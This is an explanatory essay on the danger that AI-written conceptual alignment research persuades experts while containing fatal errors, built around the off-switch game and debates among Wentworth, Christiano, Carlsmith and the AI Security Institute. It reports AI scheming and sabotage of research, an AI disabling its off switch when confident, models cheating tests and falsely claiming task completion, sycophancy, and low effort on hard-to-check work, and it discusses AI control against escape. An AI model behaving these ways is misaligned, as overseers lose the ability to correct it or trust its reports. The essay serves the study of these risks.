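# Persuasive but flawed AI-generated conceptual alignment research

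## What conceptual alignment research is and how it is judged

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what the people responsible for them intend, including systems more capable than those people. Conceptual alignment research is the part of alignment research that neither an experiment nor a formal proof can check when someone has to decide whether to rely on it, so people can judge it only by thinking and arguing about it. It includes arguments about how an advanced AI would behave and many proposals for safe designs.

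This matters more now because AI developers intend to have AI systems do much of alignment research. An AI system could write a theoretical proposal that reads well and convinces experts but is wrong, and people might not discover the error until they had built something on it.

### The plan to automate alignment research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a simple picture of the alignment problem in an April 2025 talk on automating alignment. The "capability frontier" is the most powerful AI system a developer has built so far, and the "safety range" is the level of capability the developer knows how to make safe. Very roughly, solving alignment means keeping the frontier inside the safety range up to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. Carlsmith points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that AI labour may soon push the frontier forward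 very fast. If safety work still depends on slow and scarce human researchers at that point, they will probably run out of time.

The proposed remedy is to use AI labour on the safety side too. In a 2023 podcast interview (AXRP episode 24), Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, described a plan to train a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then ask it to work out how to align superintelligence. Carlsmith borrows Leike's name for the target, an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), meaning AI labour that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues that building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence directly, and it seems to him a good deal easier.

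*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the plan as a chain. Copies of one AI agent work with human researchers to study how to align its successor. They combine many pieces of research into an overall safety assessment, a judgement of how likely the successor is to be misaligned. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys the successor, which then helps assess the next agent, and so on. Humans hand over a larger share of the research at each step.

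The chain fails if the first agent is scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective), because it could then sabotage the research. Bowkis and colleagues set that case aside. They worry that research can look compelling yet contain a critical error that nobody notices, which can happen even if the AI has no ill intent.

Parts of the plan are already under way. Leike, by then at Anthropic, reported in *Alignment is not solved* that during 2025 the company's model Claude came to write almost all research code and run standard experimental workflows mostly by itself. Bowkis and colleagues report that by mid-2026 agents were also optimising against alignment measures that human researchers had devised.

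### Three kinds of domain

A task is much easier to automate if someone can tell good output from bad. The developer can train the AI on that judgement, or at least try things and keep what works. So Carlsmith sorts fields of research by how people evaluate work in them.

In some fields, as he puts it, a number goes up, meaning that researchers have a clear quantitative measure that improves with better work. His standard example is cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts internet text, so lower is better. A lot of capabilities research, which aims to make AI more powerful, relies on measures like this. Some alignment work does too. For example, a team can count how often a model cheats on coding tests and try to reduce the count.

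Evaluation in normal science is fuzzier. Biologists and physicists ask whether an experiment was well conducted, what the result means, whether the interpretation fits other data and what it predicts. No single number settles these questions, yet experts in these fields have reached a lot of agreement and made clear progress. Carlsmith attributes this to constant contact with experiment and to formal methods such as mathematical proof, which people can check fairly reliably even without a computer. He counts mathematics as normal science for this reason. Fields where experiments are harder to run offer some support for his explanation. Neuroscientists have limited experimental access to the brain, economists often can't run controlled experiments, and both have a harder time settling disputes.

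Much alignment research is normal science in this sense, and is usually called empirical alignment research. In one of Carlsmith's examples, researchers trained language models on insecure code and found that the models became misaligned much more broadly. In another, researchers found that penalising a model for stating bad intentions in its written reasoning hid the cheating without removing it. A sceptic can rerun such experiments or design a new one, often in less time than a biology experiment would take, because the researchers are studying a computer program.

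Conceptual research has neither support. Carlsmith's paradigm cases are philosophy, futurism and some kinds of political debate. People in these fields may draw on data, but the data don't settle the question, and no answer appears later to check their conclusions against. Disagreement is wide and persistent, and Carlsmith thinks humans have a pretty weak record of evaluating such work. He notes that analytic philosophers agree reasonably well about which papers are good, even while they disagree about which conclusions are true. That is somewhat reassuring for anyone who wants to train an AI to write good philosophy, but less so for anyone who needs the conclusion to be correct, since a paper can meet the profession's standard of quality and still be wrong.

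His list of conceptual alignment research is long and contains a good part of the field's best-known work:

- Nick Bostrom's early case, in 2014, for worrying about the alignment problem at all
- a 2019 analysis by Evan Hubinger and colleagues of the risk that training produces a system with an objective of its own
- several attempts to define "agency" formally
- the original proposal, from 2018, that people could supervise AI systems by having two of them debate
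- Google DeepMind's overall approach to the safety of advanced AI, published in 2025

The word "conceptual" here describes how people can check a piece of work, not how much insight it took. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. A forecast of what AI companies will do in ten years is conceptual research even if it takes little insight, because nobody can check it today.

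The forecast also shows why the definition mentions a time. In ten years everyone will know what the companies did, but someone who has to act on the forecast now can't wait. Work can also change category. Ideas about deceptive AI systems and supervision by debate began as pure theory, and parts of them became testable once AI systems were capable enough to serve as test subjects.

Carlsmith thinks that more conceptual work, as well as experiments, will be necessary on the way to superintelligence, though perhaps not much more to reach an alignment MVP. Even the safety case for an alignment MVP is partly conceptual in his view, because someone has to combine many experiments on today's systems into a judgement about a system not yet deployed. He is cautiously hopeful that automated empirical research can help people judge the conceptual work.

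Readers can also judge research by where it came from. Carlsmith calls this process-focused evaluation, as opposed to output-focused evaluation, which looks at the work itself. A reader of a string theory textbook can try to follow the physics, or can ask who the professors are and who reviewed the book. Most people do some of both, and the two interact. For example, a detective believes an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect doesn't seem able to invent that much consistent detail. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be very weak evidence. Similarly, readers of a colleague's theoretical paper usually have good grounds to think that the colleague was trying to get it right. With an AI system those grounds may be missing, so readers have to rely more on the argument itself.

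### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and training for approval

Leike makes a related distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks, which Bowkis and colleagues adopt. A task is crisp if people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the right answer, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. It is fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. People easily recognise a picture of a bus, for example, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues use the term "hard-to-supervise" only for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light travelled. Physicists held this belief despite a lack of evidence, and gave it up only after the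 Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's paper of 1905.

On their account, deciding what an experiment on one AI system implies about a more powerful one is hard to supervise. Even empirical alignment research therefore has a fuzzy part, so the distinction between conceptual and empirical work is not the same as the one between fuzzy and crisp work. Capabilities research has fuzzy parts too, but Griffin argues in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) that benchmark scores eventually show whether a capabilities research idea was good. The corresponding test in alignment would be to deploy a dangerous system and see what it does. Leike calls automated alignment research "a hard fuzzy task".

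When answers cannot be scored automatically, developers commonly use approval training, in which a model is trained to produce what human raters like. In the usual version, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of the model's answers and say which is better. The developer trains a second model to predict these preferences, then adjusts the first model so that its answers get high predicted ratings. The second model is used in place of the raters because they could not read the millions of answers that training requires. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic have all used such human feedback to turn raw language models into assistants. The training is based only on the raters' opinions. When raters can recognise a good answer, training for approval is much the same as training for quality, but on a hard-to-supervise task approval and quality can differ, and the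 method may then favour errors that raters miss. Scalable oversight is a family of proposed remedies that use AI assistance to help people judge work they could not judge alone.

Plausible but flawed research convinces informed readers but contains an error fatal to its conclusion. The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls it "slop", which is likely to confuse readers because the word usually means something else. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people with backgrounds in writing, language technology, philosophy and related fields to define the word. Their definitions mentioned irrelevance, repetition, factual mistakes and incoherence. Readers notice most of those defects, but the dangerous sort of flawed alignment proposal would be relevant, coherent and well organised. The quantity of interest is the reviewer's detection rate, the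 share of flawed proposals that they recognise as flawed.

### A worked example: the off-switch game

A human-written argument from 2016 shows how a proposal can be formally correct and still leave the important question open. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes a definition that calls a system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' corrections despite such incentives. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a way to get this cooperation without programming it in separately, which is to build an AI that aims at whatever the human wants and is uncertain what that is.

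In their game, the AI is considering an action worth *U* to the human. The human can tell whether *U* is positive or negative, but the AI has only a probability distribution over *U*. The AI moves first and has three options. It can bypass the human and act at once, which yields *U*. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can defer by announcing the action and waiting for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

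Suppose, for example, that the AI thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the AI defers to an overseer who never errs, the action goes ahead only if it is good, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. An AI that wants the best outcome for the human therefore doesn't disable its off switch. The paper's first theorem generalises this result by showing that, with a perfectly rational overseer, deferring is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the AI gives some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad. This is because the overseer's decision provides information about *U* without reducing the payoff, and such information can't make a rational agent worse off in expectation.

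The result can change if the AI is more confident and the overseer is slightly fallible. If the action is good with probability 0.99 and the overseer makes the wrong call 5% of the time, acting yields 9.9 − 0.1 = 9.8. Deferring yields 0.99 × 0.95 × 10 from good actions that the overseer allows, minus 0.01 × 0.05 × 10 from bad ones that the overseer fails to block, or about 9.4. The AI no longer defers, because it expects the overseer to block a good action about 5% of the time and a bad one only about 1% of the time.

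| AI's probability that the action is good | Overseer's error rate | Value of acting | Value of deferring | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0% | 2.0 | 6.0 | defer |
| 0.60 | 5% | 2.0 | 5.5 | defer |
| 0.95 | 5% | 9.0 | 9.0 | indifferent |
| 0.99 | 0% | 9.8 | 9.9 | defer |
| 0.99 | 5% | 9.8 | 9.4 | act |

When the stakes are equal on both sides, acting is worth 10(2*p* − 1) and deferring is worth 10(*p* − *e*), where *p* is the AI's probability that the action is good and *e* is the overseer's error rate. An AI that leans towards acting will defer only while *e* is smaller than 1 − *p*, that is, while it believes the overseer is wrong less often than it is itself. This is uncomfortable because people most need to be able to switch off an AI that is confident and mistaken.

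The algebra is correct in both cases. The difference comes entirely from the assumptions about the overseer and the AI's beliefs, and rechecking the theorem won't show whether those assumptions will hold for a real system.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues know this and spend a section of the paper on it. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which had better not offer its passenger a big red off switch. They then model an overseer who errs at random, mostly when little is at stake (a kinder assumption than the flat 5% above), and an AI whose belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The advantage of deferring over the AI's best alternative comes out as

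*σ*² × *R* − |*μ*| × *C*

where *R* is the average rate at which the overseer's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, a rough gauge of rationality, and *C* is the probability that the overseer overrules the AI's best guess. Uncertainty in the AI and good sense in the overseer favour deferring. A strong prior opinion in the AI counts against it. Nor can designers simply make the AI as unsure as possible, because a system that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants becomes less useful. The authors also concede that their human is the AI's only source of information about *U*. Given another source, the AI might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

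If the same paper left out that section and the concessions, the remaining algebra would still be correct, but the conclusion that an AI uncertain about human preferences will accept being switched off would be false as a general claim. The paper would then be plausible but flawed research. To catch the flaw, a reviewer would have to think of the toddler example, or a similar one, unprompted.

Other researchers later examined the assumptions. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg and colleagues (2017) worked out the AI's choice for arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary patterns of human error, arguing that the original's normal distribution and its particular model of error are typically unrealistic. Carey (2017) raised a more basic problem in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the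 game. He asked what happens if the AI is uncertain in the prescribed way but a programmer has made a mistake in how the AI represents human values.

In Carey's basic game, the AI has a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the human wants. In 10% of cases, the AI's reward function contains a sign error, so it computes the −50 outcome as +54. This AI takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. The −50 outcome therefore occurs 5% of the time, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the human can hope to gain in the other cases, so no human strategy makes the game worth playing. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty AI has no incentive to obey it. Hard-coding obedience to the button raises the expected value to 0.9, but the losses return when Carey gives the AI a path around the state in which the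 button works.

The earlier theorems still hold, because they assume that the AI updates correctly from a correct starting point, and Carey's faulty AI does not. Carey objects that people want an off switch for when something in the design has gone wrong, but the theorems guarantee one only when the relevant parts of the design are right. He would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, and he thinks this could probably be described within the same framework.

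Anyone can verify Carey's arithmetic and the original theorem. But in 2017, no experiment on an advanced AI system could have shown whether a sign error in a three-move game is a fair model of how a real AI system would go wrong.

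## The case that plausible but wrong research is the main danger

Critics had time to examine the off-switch game after it appeared in 2016, because no developer was about to rely on its conclusion when building a superintelligence. Wentworth worries about a developer with less time. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (January 2025), he argues that catastrophe would typically come through alignment research that looks right but is wrong. He wrote the post to criticise a rival research programme, but this argument doesn't depend on that criticism.

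### The laboratory that thinks it has the answer

Wentworth starts from a deliberately oversimplified two-stage model. Early transformative AI comes first and is roughly as capable as a human, which is enough to speed up research dramatically. Superintelligence comes later. He assumes that superintelligence will kill or permanently disempower people unless someone solves certain technical problems before building it, and that nobody currently knows how to solve them. He thinks the early system probably won't kill anyone itself. The important question is whether it really solves the problems that superintelligence poses.

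In Wentworth's scenario, a laboratory builds the early system and notices that it can do AI research very fast. The alignment team asks it how to align superintelligence, and the system "spits out some slop, as AI does". The answer looks fine at first glance. The team can't test it conclusively without building a superintelligence and risking death if the answer is wrong. The team also has little practice in judging such answers, since all its previous work was on making current models behave. So the laboratory concludes that it has solved the problem, implements the proposal and lets its AI improve itself. If anyone discovers the mistake, it is already too late.

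This scenario doesn't require bad intentions from anyone, including the AI. Wentworth calls it the median path to disaster and says he extrapolated it from how major laboratories behave today.

Wentworth adds seven variants, which he thinks account for a lot of the probability. Three of them don't require convincing research. In one, the laboratory never asks its alignment team to work on superintelligence. In another, its leaders only want the team to make the project look safe. In the third, the team does find a solution, but a large organisation implements a garbled, simplified version that doesn't work. A commenter objected that these are failures of leadership, which technical research can't fix. Wentworth replied that technical understanding helps here too, because managers and regulators find it much easier to act sensibly in a well-understood field like electrical engineering. That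 may be true, but these three variants support only the broader claim that people will mishandle superintelligence in one way or another. He gives no separate probabilities, so readers can't tell how much of the danger he attributes to flawed research.

The other four variants are all about misjudging what the AI produces:

- The AI is sycophantic and comes up with clever arguments that the team's favourite ideas will work.
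- Someone asks the AI to attack its own proposal, or to prove that it will work, and gets arguments that sound good and have "subtle and lethal loopholes".
- Someone examines the AI's internals and correctly concludes that it isn't scheming, which leaves open whether its answers are right.
- Someone devises a test to tell real solutions from slop, but the test measures something else. Wentworth regards this as the normal result of experiments in a field that nobody understands deeply.

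The variant with self-criticism matters most for what follows, because asking the AI to check its own work is an obvious remedy. Wentworth objects that arguments that sound good to a particular group of researchers are much easier to find than a solution to the problem, so an AI searching for something that will satisfy those researchers will find such an argument first. Asking for criticism starts another search of the same kind, judged by the same people.

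Wentworth made a similar point in the discussion below the post. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had suggested that a user could catch an AI that occasionally lies about a question with a numerical answer by asking for a justification, then rephrasing the question and comparing the results. Wentworth replied that typical falsehoods aren't random numbers. Suppose most experts in a field believe something false, a few dissenters are right, and raters rewarded the AI in training for agreeing with the majority. The AI will then give the same wrong answer, with the same respectable argument, however the user phrases the question. Wentworth said that solving this problem takes more than asking twice, though he didn't claim that it is very hard.

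Another reader asked why an AI as good as a human alignment researcher wouldn't recognize that it was writing rubbish. Wentworth answered with the example of a language model that only predicts text. It would write first-rate alignment research if given the right prompt, but with a different prompt it would write what mediocre researchers write, because that is the most likely continuation, and nothing would lead it to consider what a better researcher might say. He then asked why training would produce an AI that actively avoids such errors when avoiding them earns no extra reward. This last step assumes that the people giving the reward can't see the errors, which is what the two sides disagree about.

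The story is a forecast that rests only partly on observation. Developers already use AI for alignment research, and users report weak work on questions that are hard to check. Wentworth extrapolates that much more capable systems will have the same weakness and that a laboratory will mistake their output for a solution. But his best guess is that strong AI is still about one transformer-scale breakthrough away (the transformer is the design behind current language models), and he concedes that extrapolating from today's models makes a lot less sense in that case.

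### A chain that breaks at one link

A laboratory might avoid the two-stage story by asking each AI to align only a slightly more capable successor, rather than to produce the whole solution, as in the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Wentworth thinks this makes the requirement stricter, because somebody still has to solve the alignment of superintelligence at the end. Each generation therefore has to get the next one to do real work on the problem as well as prevent it from causing harm, and the first people in the chain have to start this process.

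The difficulty remains even if current models are almost good enough to take over AI research and their faults, such as mild sycophancy, are fairly easy to fix. The first link is then sound, but a model at some later link may be able to build its successor without being able to align it, because success at building is easier to check. If a developer doubts that a new system is superintelligent, it can ask the system to earn an enormous amount of money, and even faking the result would take great ability. There is no similar test for alignment, since the developer has to distinguish an aligned system from one that only appears aligned, and this becomes harder as systems become more capable. Using more computing power for alignment research won't help much if nobody can tell which results are good.

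Small risks also accumulate over a chain of handovers. If each of ten handovers had an independent 95% chance of going well, all ten would succeed only about 60% of the time. Real handovers wouldn't be independent, and a method that had worked nine times might well work a tenth. But a mistake common to all of them could also persist through the first nine and cause harm only when a system was capable enough for it to matter.

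The contrast between capability and alignment is less sharp for small steps than for large ones. Developers overfit to capability benchmarks too, and a model that answers doctoral-level exam questions isn't necessarily a good researcher. Developers may also be able to demand some property that is stronger than alignment but easier to verify, and accept the extra burden of meeting it. So the argument is a reason to think a link will probably break if nobody improves the methods of checking, but it can't be used to predict which one.

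### The Institute's argument, premise by premise

Bowkis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion but state their premises one at a time, which makes it easier to see what supports each premise.

The argument starts from premises that mostly follow from definitions. The research must produce an overall safety assessment that shows the risk is low and is also calibrated, so that if many agents were each assessed as having a 5% risk of scheming, about one in twenty would in fact be scheming. If the new agent will itself do alignment research, the assessment must also cover whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the agent's successor. Even without sabotage, the programme can fail in two ways. The researchers may find no solution and know it, in which case the developer can at least decide to stop. Or they may produce an assessment that contains an undetected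 error, in which case the developer goes ahead with confidence.

The next premise is that the assessment involves hard-to-supervise tasks. Bowkis and colleagues concentrate on two, one of which is measuring by proxy. Developers can't safely test an advanced AI by deploying it, so they use substitutes such as honesty tests, probes of the model's internal activity and experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge how much each result reveals about the property of interest. Work that looks purely technical also involves small judgements of this sort. For example, an agent that searches automatically for bad behaviour in another model has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation and how to interpret what the model did.

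The other task is combining the evidence. Ten papers that each suggest the next agent isn't scheming look like a strong case if they are independent. But all ten may assume the same theory of how AI models behave, and an error in that theory would undermine them all. The overall assessment can then be badly overconfident even though every paper is correct within its stated uncertainty. A reader of Bowkis and colleagues' forum summary compared this with the pricing of mortgage-backed securities before 2008. The analysts' mathematics was sound, but they had estimated the correlations from a period when house prices had only risen. The reader doubted that better aggregation would have helped, because nobody inside the process had a reason to question how the problem was framed.

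It is hard to dispute that nobody can safely measure a dangerous AI's alignment directly, but there is weaker support for the claim that people misjudge the proxies used instead. Bowkis and colleagues argue for that claim with examples from the history of science, including the long belief in the aether, and from fields where hypotheses are hard to test, such as psychology. Those cases show that whole fields can be wrong for a long time, but not how often alignment researchers are wrong when they read a safety assessment.

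These premises imply that research will contain systematic errors that reviewers miss, whether people or AI agents trained by people do the work. Bowkis and colleagues add that current models already make many errors in complex research. They cite convincing but false mathematical proofs, unfinished work that models oversell, and figures from developers' own reports. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. Models may do worse on conceptual work. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt writes that AIs seem to "barely try at all" on tasks that are very hard to check, especially conceptual and writing tasks. Greenblatt, an experienced user, presents this as his own impression.

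These observations support the premise only partly, because people noticed all of these errors. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to debates on AI safety, draws a more worrying conclusion from the same fact. He distinguishes an AI that doesn't try very hard and mainly wants to appear successful from one that tries hard but makes innocent mistakes because the problem is beyond it. Ordinary users can see the lack of effort even in easy tasks, so developers have a strong reason to fix it. The resulting AIs might seem well aligned but still be unable to solve hard alignment problems reliably, and their flawed solutions might look good to people and to the AIs themselves. Dai suggests that these innocent mistakes could be the more serious problem because they are harder to see.

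Human researchers make undetected errors too, so the argument also has to compare AI research with human research. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that errors will be harder to spot in AI research.

| Reason | How it hides an error | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation pressure | Training on human ratings removes the errors that raters notice and leaves the ones they miss | An argument from how the training works, which experiments can test |
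| Alien mistakes | AI agents go wrong in places where a human colleague wouldn't, so reviewers don't look there | An argument with a hypothetical example |
| More correlated research | Copies of one model share weights, training data and blind spots, so their agreement proves less | The sharing is a fact; the effect on safety assessments is an argument |
| Research volume | Reviewers have less time for each paper, and the papers depend on one another in more ways | An argument, with some support from research on how people use automated advice |
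| Arguments people can't follow | A solution may use concepts or rules of thumb that no human understands | A prediction about future systems |

In their example of an alien mistake, an agent writes a test for scheming and saves it as "scheming_test.py", which lets the model under test see what the test is for. A human researcher probably wouldn't do that. A reviewer could fix it in seconds but might never think to check the file name.

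The five reasons apply at different times. Training on human ratings and copying a single model are current practice, but arguments beyond human understanding belong to a later stage. Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents at that stage to propose their own measures of alignment. A flaw in such a measure would spread to all the research that optimises against it. None of the five reasons is a direct comparison of how many known errors the same reviewers miss in human and in AI research. Bowkis and colleagues propose related experiments as future work, including one in which an AI hides errors in a body of papers and an AI-assisted team tries to find them.

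### Why trial and error may not help

Science has made a great deal of progress despite poor individual judgement. When researchers build on a wrong result and something fails to fit, they revise it. Bowkis and colleagues accept that this works well in physics, where tests are easy, and less well in psychology. They argue that in alignment the correction may come too late, because the deployment of a misaligned AI could be what reveals that an assessment was too optimistic. Agents would therefore have to do the hard-to-supervise tasks well the first time.

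Griffin, whose colleagues at the Institute wrote that paper, explains the difficulty as a trade-off in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*. The most direct way to test an idea is to carry it out in full, but this is also the most dangerous. Safer tests are less direct, and their results may not match what would happen if the idea were carried out. For example, a drug developer can give a drug to patients, who may die, or test it in a petri dish, which is harmless but may reveal little about its effects on patients.

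To show how this works for capabilities, he imagines three ways to train an AI to be economically productive. The developer could reward it for increasing the value of a virtual trading wallet, for doing the same with a real wallet, or for raising a company's valuation by any legal means. Each reward is closer than the last to what the developer wants, and the financial and legal risks grow only gradually. Even with the third method, an irresponsible company could probably try several times and learn from the results. Such rewards can also train the AI on vague tasks. A document on company culture, for example, is hard to score, but its effects should eventually appear in profits.

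Griffin doubts that alignment has a middle ground between deploying a dangerous system and rewarding research that looks good to human evaluators, and he considers both unwise. He calls tasks with this problem "unsafe to verify". The term refers to danger in the feedback itself, and he doesn't claim that automating capabilities research would be safe in other respects.

The trading examples are only illustrations, and whether alignment lacks a middle ground is an open question. Griffin says it depends partly on how much we have learned about superhuman models from empirical work on current ones, and on how continuous progress between models will be. If each new model differs only slightly from the last, testing the previous model is fairly safe and gives fairly direct evidence about the new one. One reader replied that progress so far has been rapid but very continuous, with shrinking gaps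 between releases, and found this encouraging.

Good feedback does exist for some alignment problems. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents built from Claude Opus 4.8, each assigned to train away one known fault, such as deception or sycophancy. The agents reliably improved scores on several safety benchmarks while largely preserving the models' general abilities. The paper contrasts this work with the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues, because benchmarks chosen in advance, rather than open-ended human judgement, determined whether a fix worked. So automated alignment research has succeeded where the feedback is safe and reasonably direct, which fits Griffin's account but doesn't test the claim about the remaining tasks.

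Another objection is that AI research will be full of hidden errors but won't badly mislead anyone. A commenter on Bowkis and colleagues' summary pointed out that people already trust delegated work less than their own. When they notice some bad AI research, they will realise there must be more and give all AI research less weight. Millions of AI-generated papers might then change their minds only as much as thousands of human-written ones. The commenter expects some overconfidence, because people will believe results that suit them, but thinks the main harm will be lost productivity.

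The expectation that developers will discount AI-generated alignment research is a serious reply to any scenario in which experts take AI output at face value, but discounting it would cause delay. Griffin notes that the speed of alignment research matters only relative to a deadline, because someone has to solve alignment for a given level of capability before AI reaches that level. If developers discount most alignment research while capabilities research keeps its quick feedback, they will reach the deadline with many proposals they only half trust. They would then have to wait or pick one without knowing which contains the fatal error, since a general discount on AI work wouldn't identify it.

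### Honest error or scheming

Shlegeris replied that Wentworth's post was a reasonable account of the main limitations of his field, AI control, which develops safety measures meant to work even if an AI tries to subvert them. But he found the post very unconvincing as an argument for giving control less than, say, 20% of all safety research effort. Stopping early AIs from escaping or sabotaging research on a large scale seemed to him robustly good, and he thought the burden of proof was on people who would ignore the problem. He admitted he hadn't justified a number in detail, because that would require forecasting how the development of powerful AI will go. He also said he was keen on work to get useful research out of AIs that aren't scheming, which he considers a separate problem.

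Much of this disagreement depends on how dangerous each stage is. Another commenter illustrated Wentworth's model with invented numbers. If humanity has a 10% chance of dying in the early stage and a 99% chance in the superintelligence stage, its chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%. Halving the early risk raises this to 0.95%, while reducing the later risk from 99% to 98% raises it to 1.8%. The commenter concluded that both kinds of work were worth funding. The gap depends heavily on the 99%, however. If both risks were 10%, halving either one would raise the chance of survival from 81% to 85.5%. Someone less pessimistic than Wentworth about superintelligence therefore has less reason to rank flawed research so far above scheming as a danger.

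Bad research and scheming can also occur together. Shlegeris suggested that bad research would be much harder to deal with if the AIs producing it were also scheming. Wentworth agreed that his view depended on scheming being unlikely at that point, or at least too weak or incompetent to be the main issue. He argued that if both problems stayed at roughly their present level, bad research would be by far the bigger obstacle to using AI for alignment.

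About eight months after the post, Wentworth returned to the discussion because he thought readers had wrongly assumed it was his turn to answer. He thought Shlegeris had not engaged with the core of his critique, but added that he hadn't argued strongly against Shlegeris's position either. Wentworth expects scheming in early transformative AI to be unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems, while Shlegeris expects the opposite. Wentworth wrote that "we haven't had that debate".

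## The case that humans can judge this work well enough

In Wentworth's story, the laboratory goes wrong when its alignment team reads a bad proposal and accepts it. More hopeful researchers think a careful team has a good chance of avoiding this mistake. Their oldest reason is that recognising good work usually takes less skill than producing it. Leike told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research, and that AI could therefore automate much of that research.

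### Judging and producing

Leike had set out the plan a year earlier in *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022). He argued that people needn't solve alignment once and for all if they can build a system that helps them find better techniques. In the comments, Wentworth objected that a search for strategies that look promising to a human reviewer automatically favours strategies that fool the reviewer. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that measures tend to become unreliable once people optimise for them. Wentworth wrote that evaluation isn't easier than generation when Goodhart is the main problem.

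Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had proposed some of the early methods for supervising AI with AI help, thought that people's ability to judge work they couldn't produce themselves varied by field. In mathematics, physics and computer science, people can recognise far more good work than they can produce, even without a formal statement to check. In some other fields, everything depends on complicated judgements, and people can recognise only a little more than they can produce. Alignment seemed to him to fall somewhere in between, with some parts much easier to evaluate than others.

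Wentworth attributed the variation to whether researchers have a robust mathematical formulation of what they are studying. He argued that evaluation is easy only when they have one, even in physics. Alignment researchers don't yet have such formulations for their main concepts. Christiano replied that recognising a robust formulation is much easier than coming up with one, so he didn't accept that lacking one makes evaluating research as hard as producing it.

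Wentworth also made a counting argument. Of all possible ten-page documents, some would look like good alignment proposals to a human reviewer, and fewer would both look good and be good. Each complicated extra requirement shrinks the set exponentially, so nearly all the documents that look good are bad. Another participant illustrated this with 2^200 proposals that look promising, of which 2^100 are correct. A promising proposal picked at random would then have a 1 in 2^100 chance of being correct. Longer study would help, but perhaps not enough. If five years of thought by Christiano cut the persuasive proposals to 2^150, there would still be about a million billion persuasive proposals for every correct one.

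Christiano pointed out that the same count applies to human authors. It would imply that when people try to write something that looks like good alignment work, almost all of what they write is persuasive but wrong, which he called "kind of true and kind of not true". Neither people nor AI systems pick documents at random, so the count is weak evidence of what they will write. Christiano suggested imagining a sociopathic human employee instead. Such an employee will find it easier to fool the reviewer than to do the work if the review is short, but he thinks doing good work rapidly becomes easier if the review is long and equally well-informed critics are looking for holes.

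This seems a better way to think about the problem than counting documents, but it is still an intuition, and Christiano said it depends on the kind of work. He and Wentworth agreed on where they differ. Christiano thinks delegation gets steadily easier as evaluation improves, while Wentworth thinks evaluation remains no easier than generation until the evaluator is close to perfect.

### How far the comparison with checking a proof goes

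A mathematician can often check a proof that she could never have found. She can test each step against rules that everyone accepted beforehand, and if every step is valid, the theorem holds, no matter who wrote the proof. Carlsmith's purest example of such a check is factoring. Anyone can multiply two proposed factors to see whether they give the original number, even if a superintelligence supplied them.

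Some of this applies to alignment proposals too. A reviewer can check their derivations in the same way, and can usually recognise a good objection, such as the toddler in the self-driving car, once somebody has raised it.

The comparison fails because someone has to think of the objection. A conceptual argument can have no invalid steps and still be wrong because it omits something, and the reviewer has no list of what might be missing. Looking for omissions takes much the same imagination as writing the proposal did. Mathematics doesn't remove this difficulty. Carlsmith notes that the main contribution of formal alignment work is often a precise definition meant to capture an intuitive idea, and no formal method can check whether it does.

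In the recorded talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike and his audience discussed examples from cryptography that point in opposite directions on whether evaluating work is easier than producing it. Encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, but anyone can verify a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key could have produced. Leike said the real question was whether evaluation is easier for the tasks people care about, and claimed that it is for academic research, including alignment.

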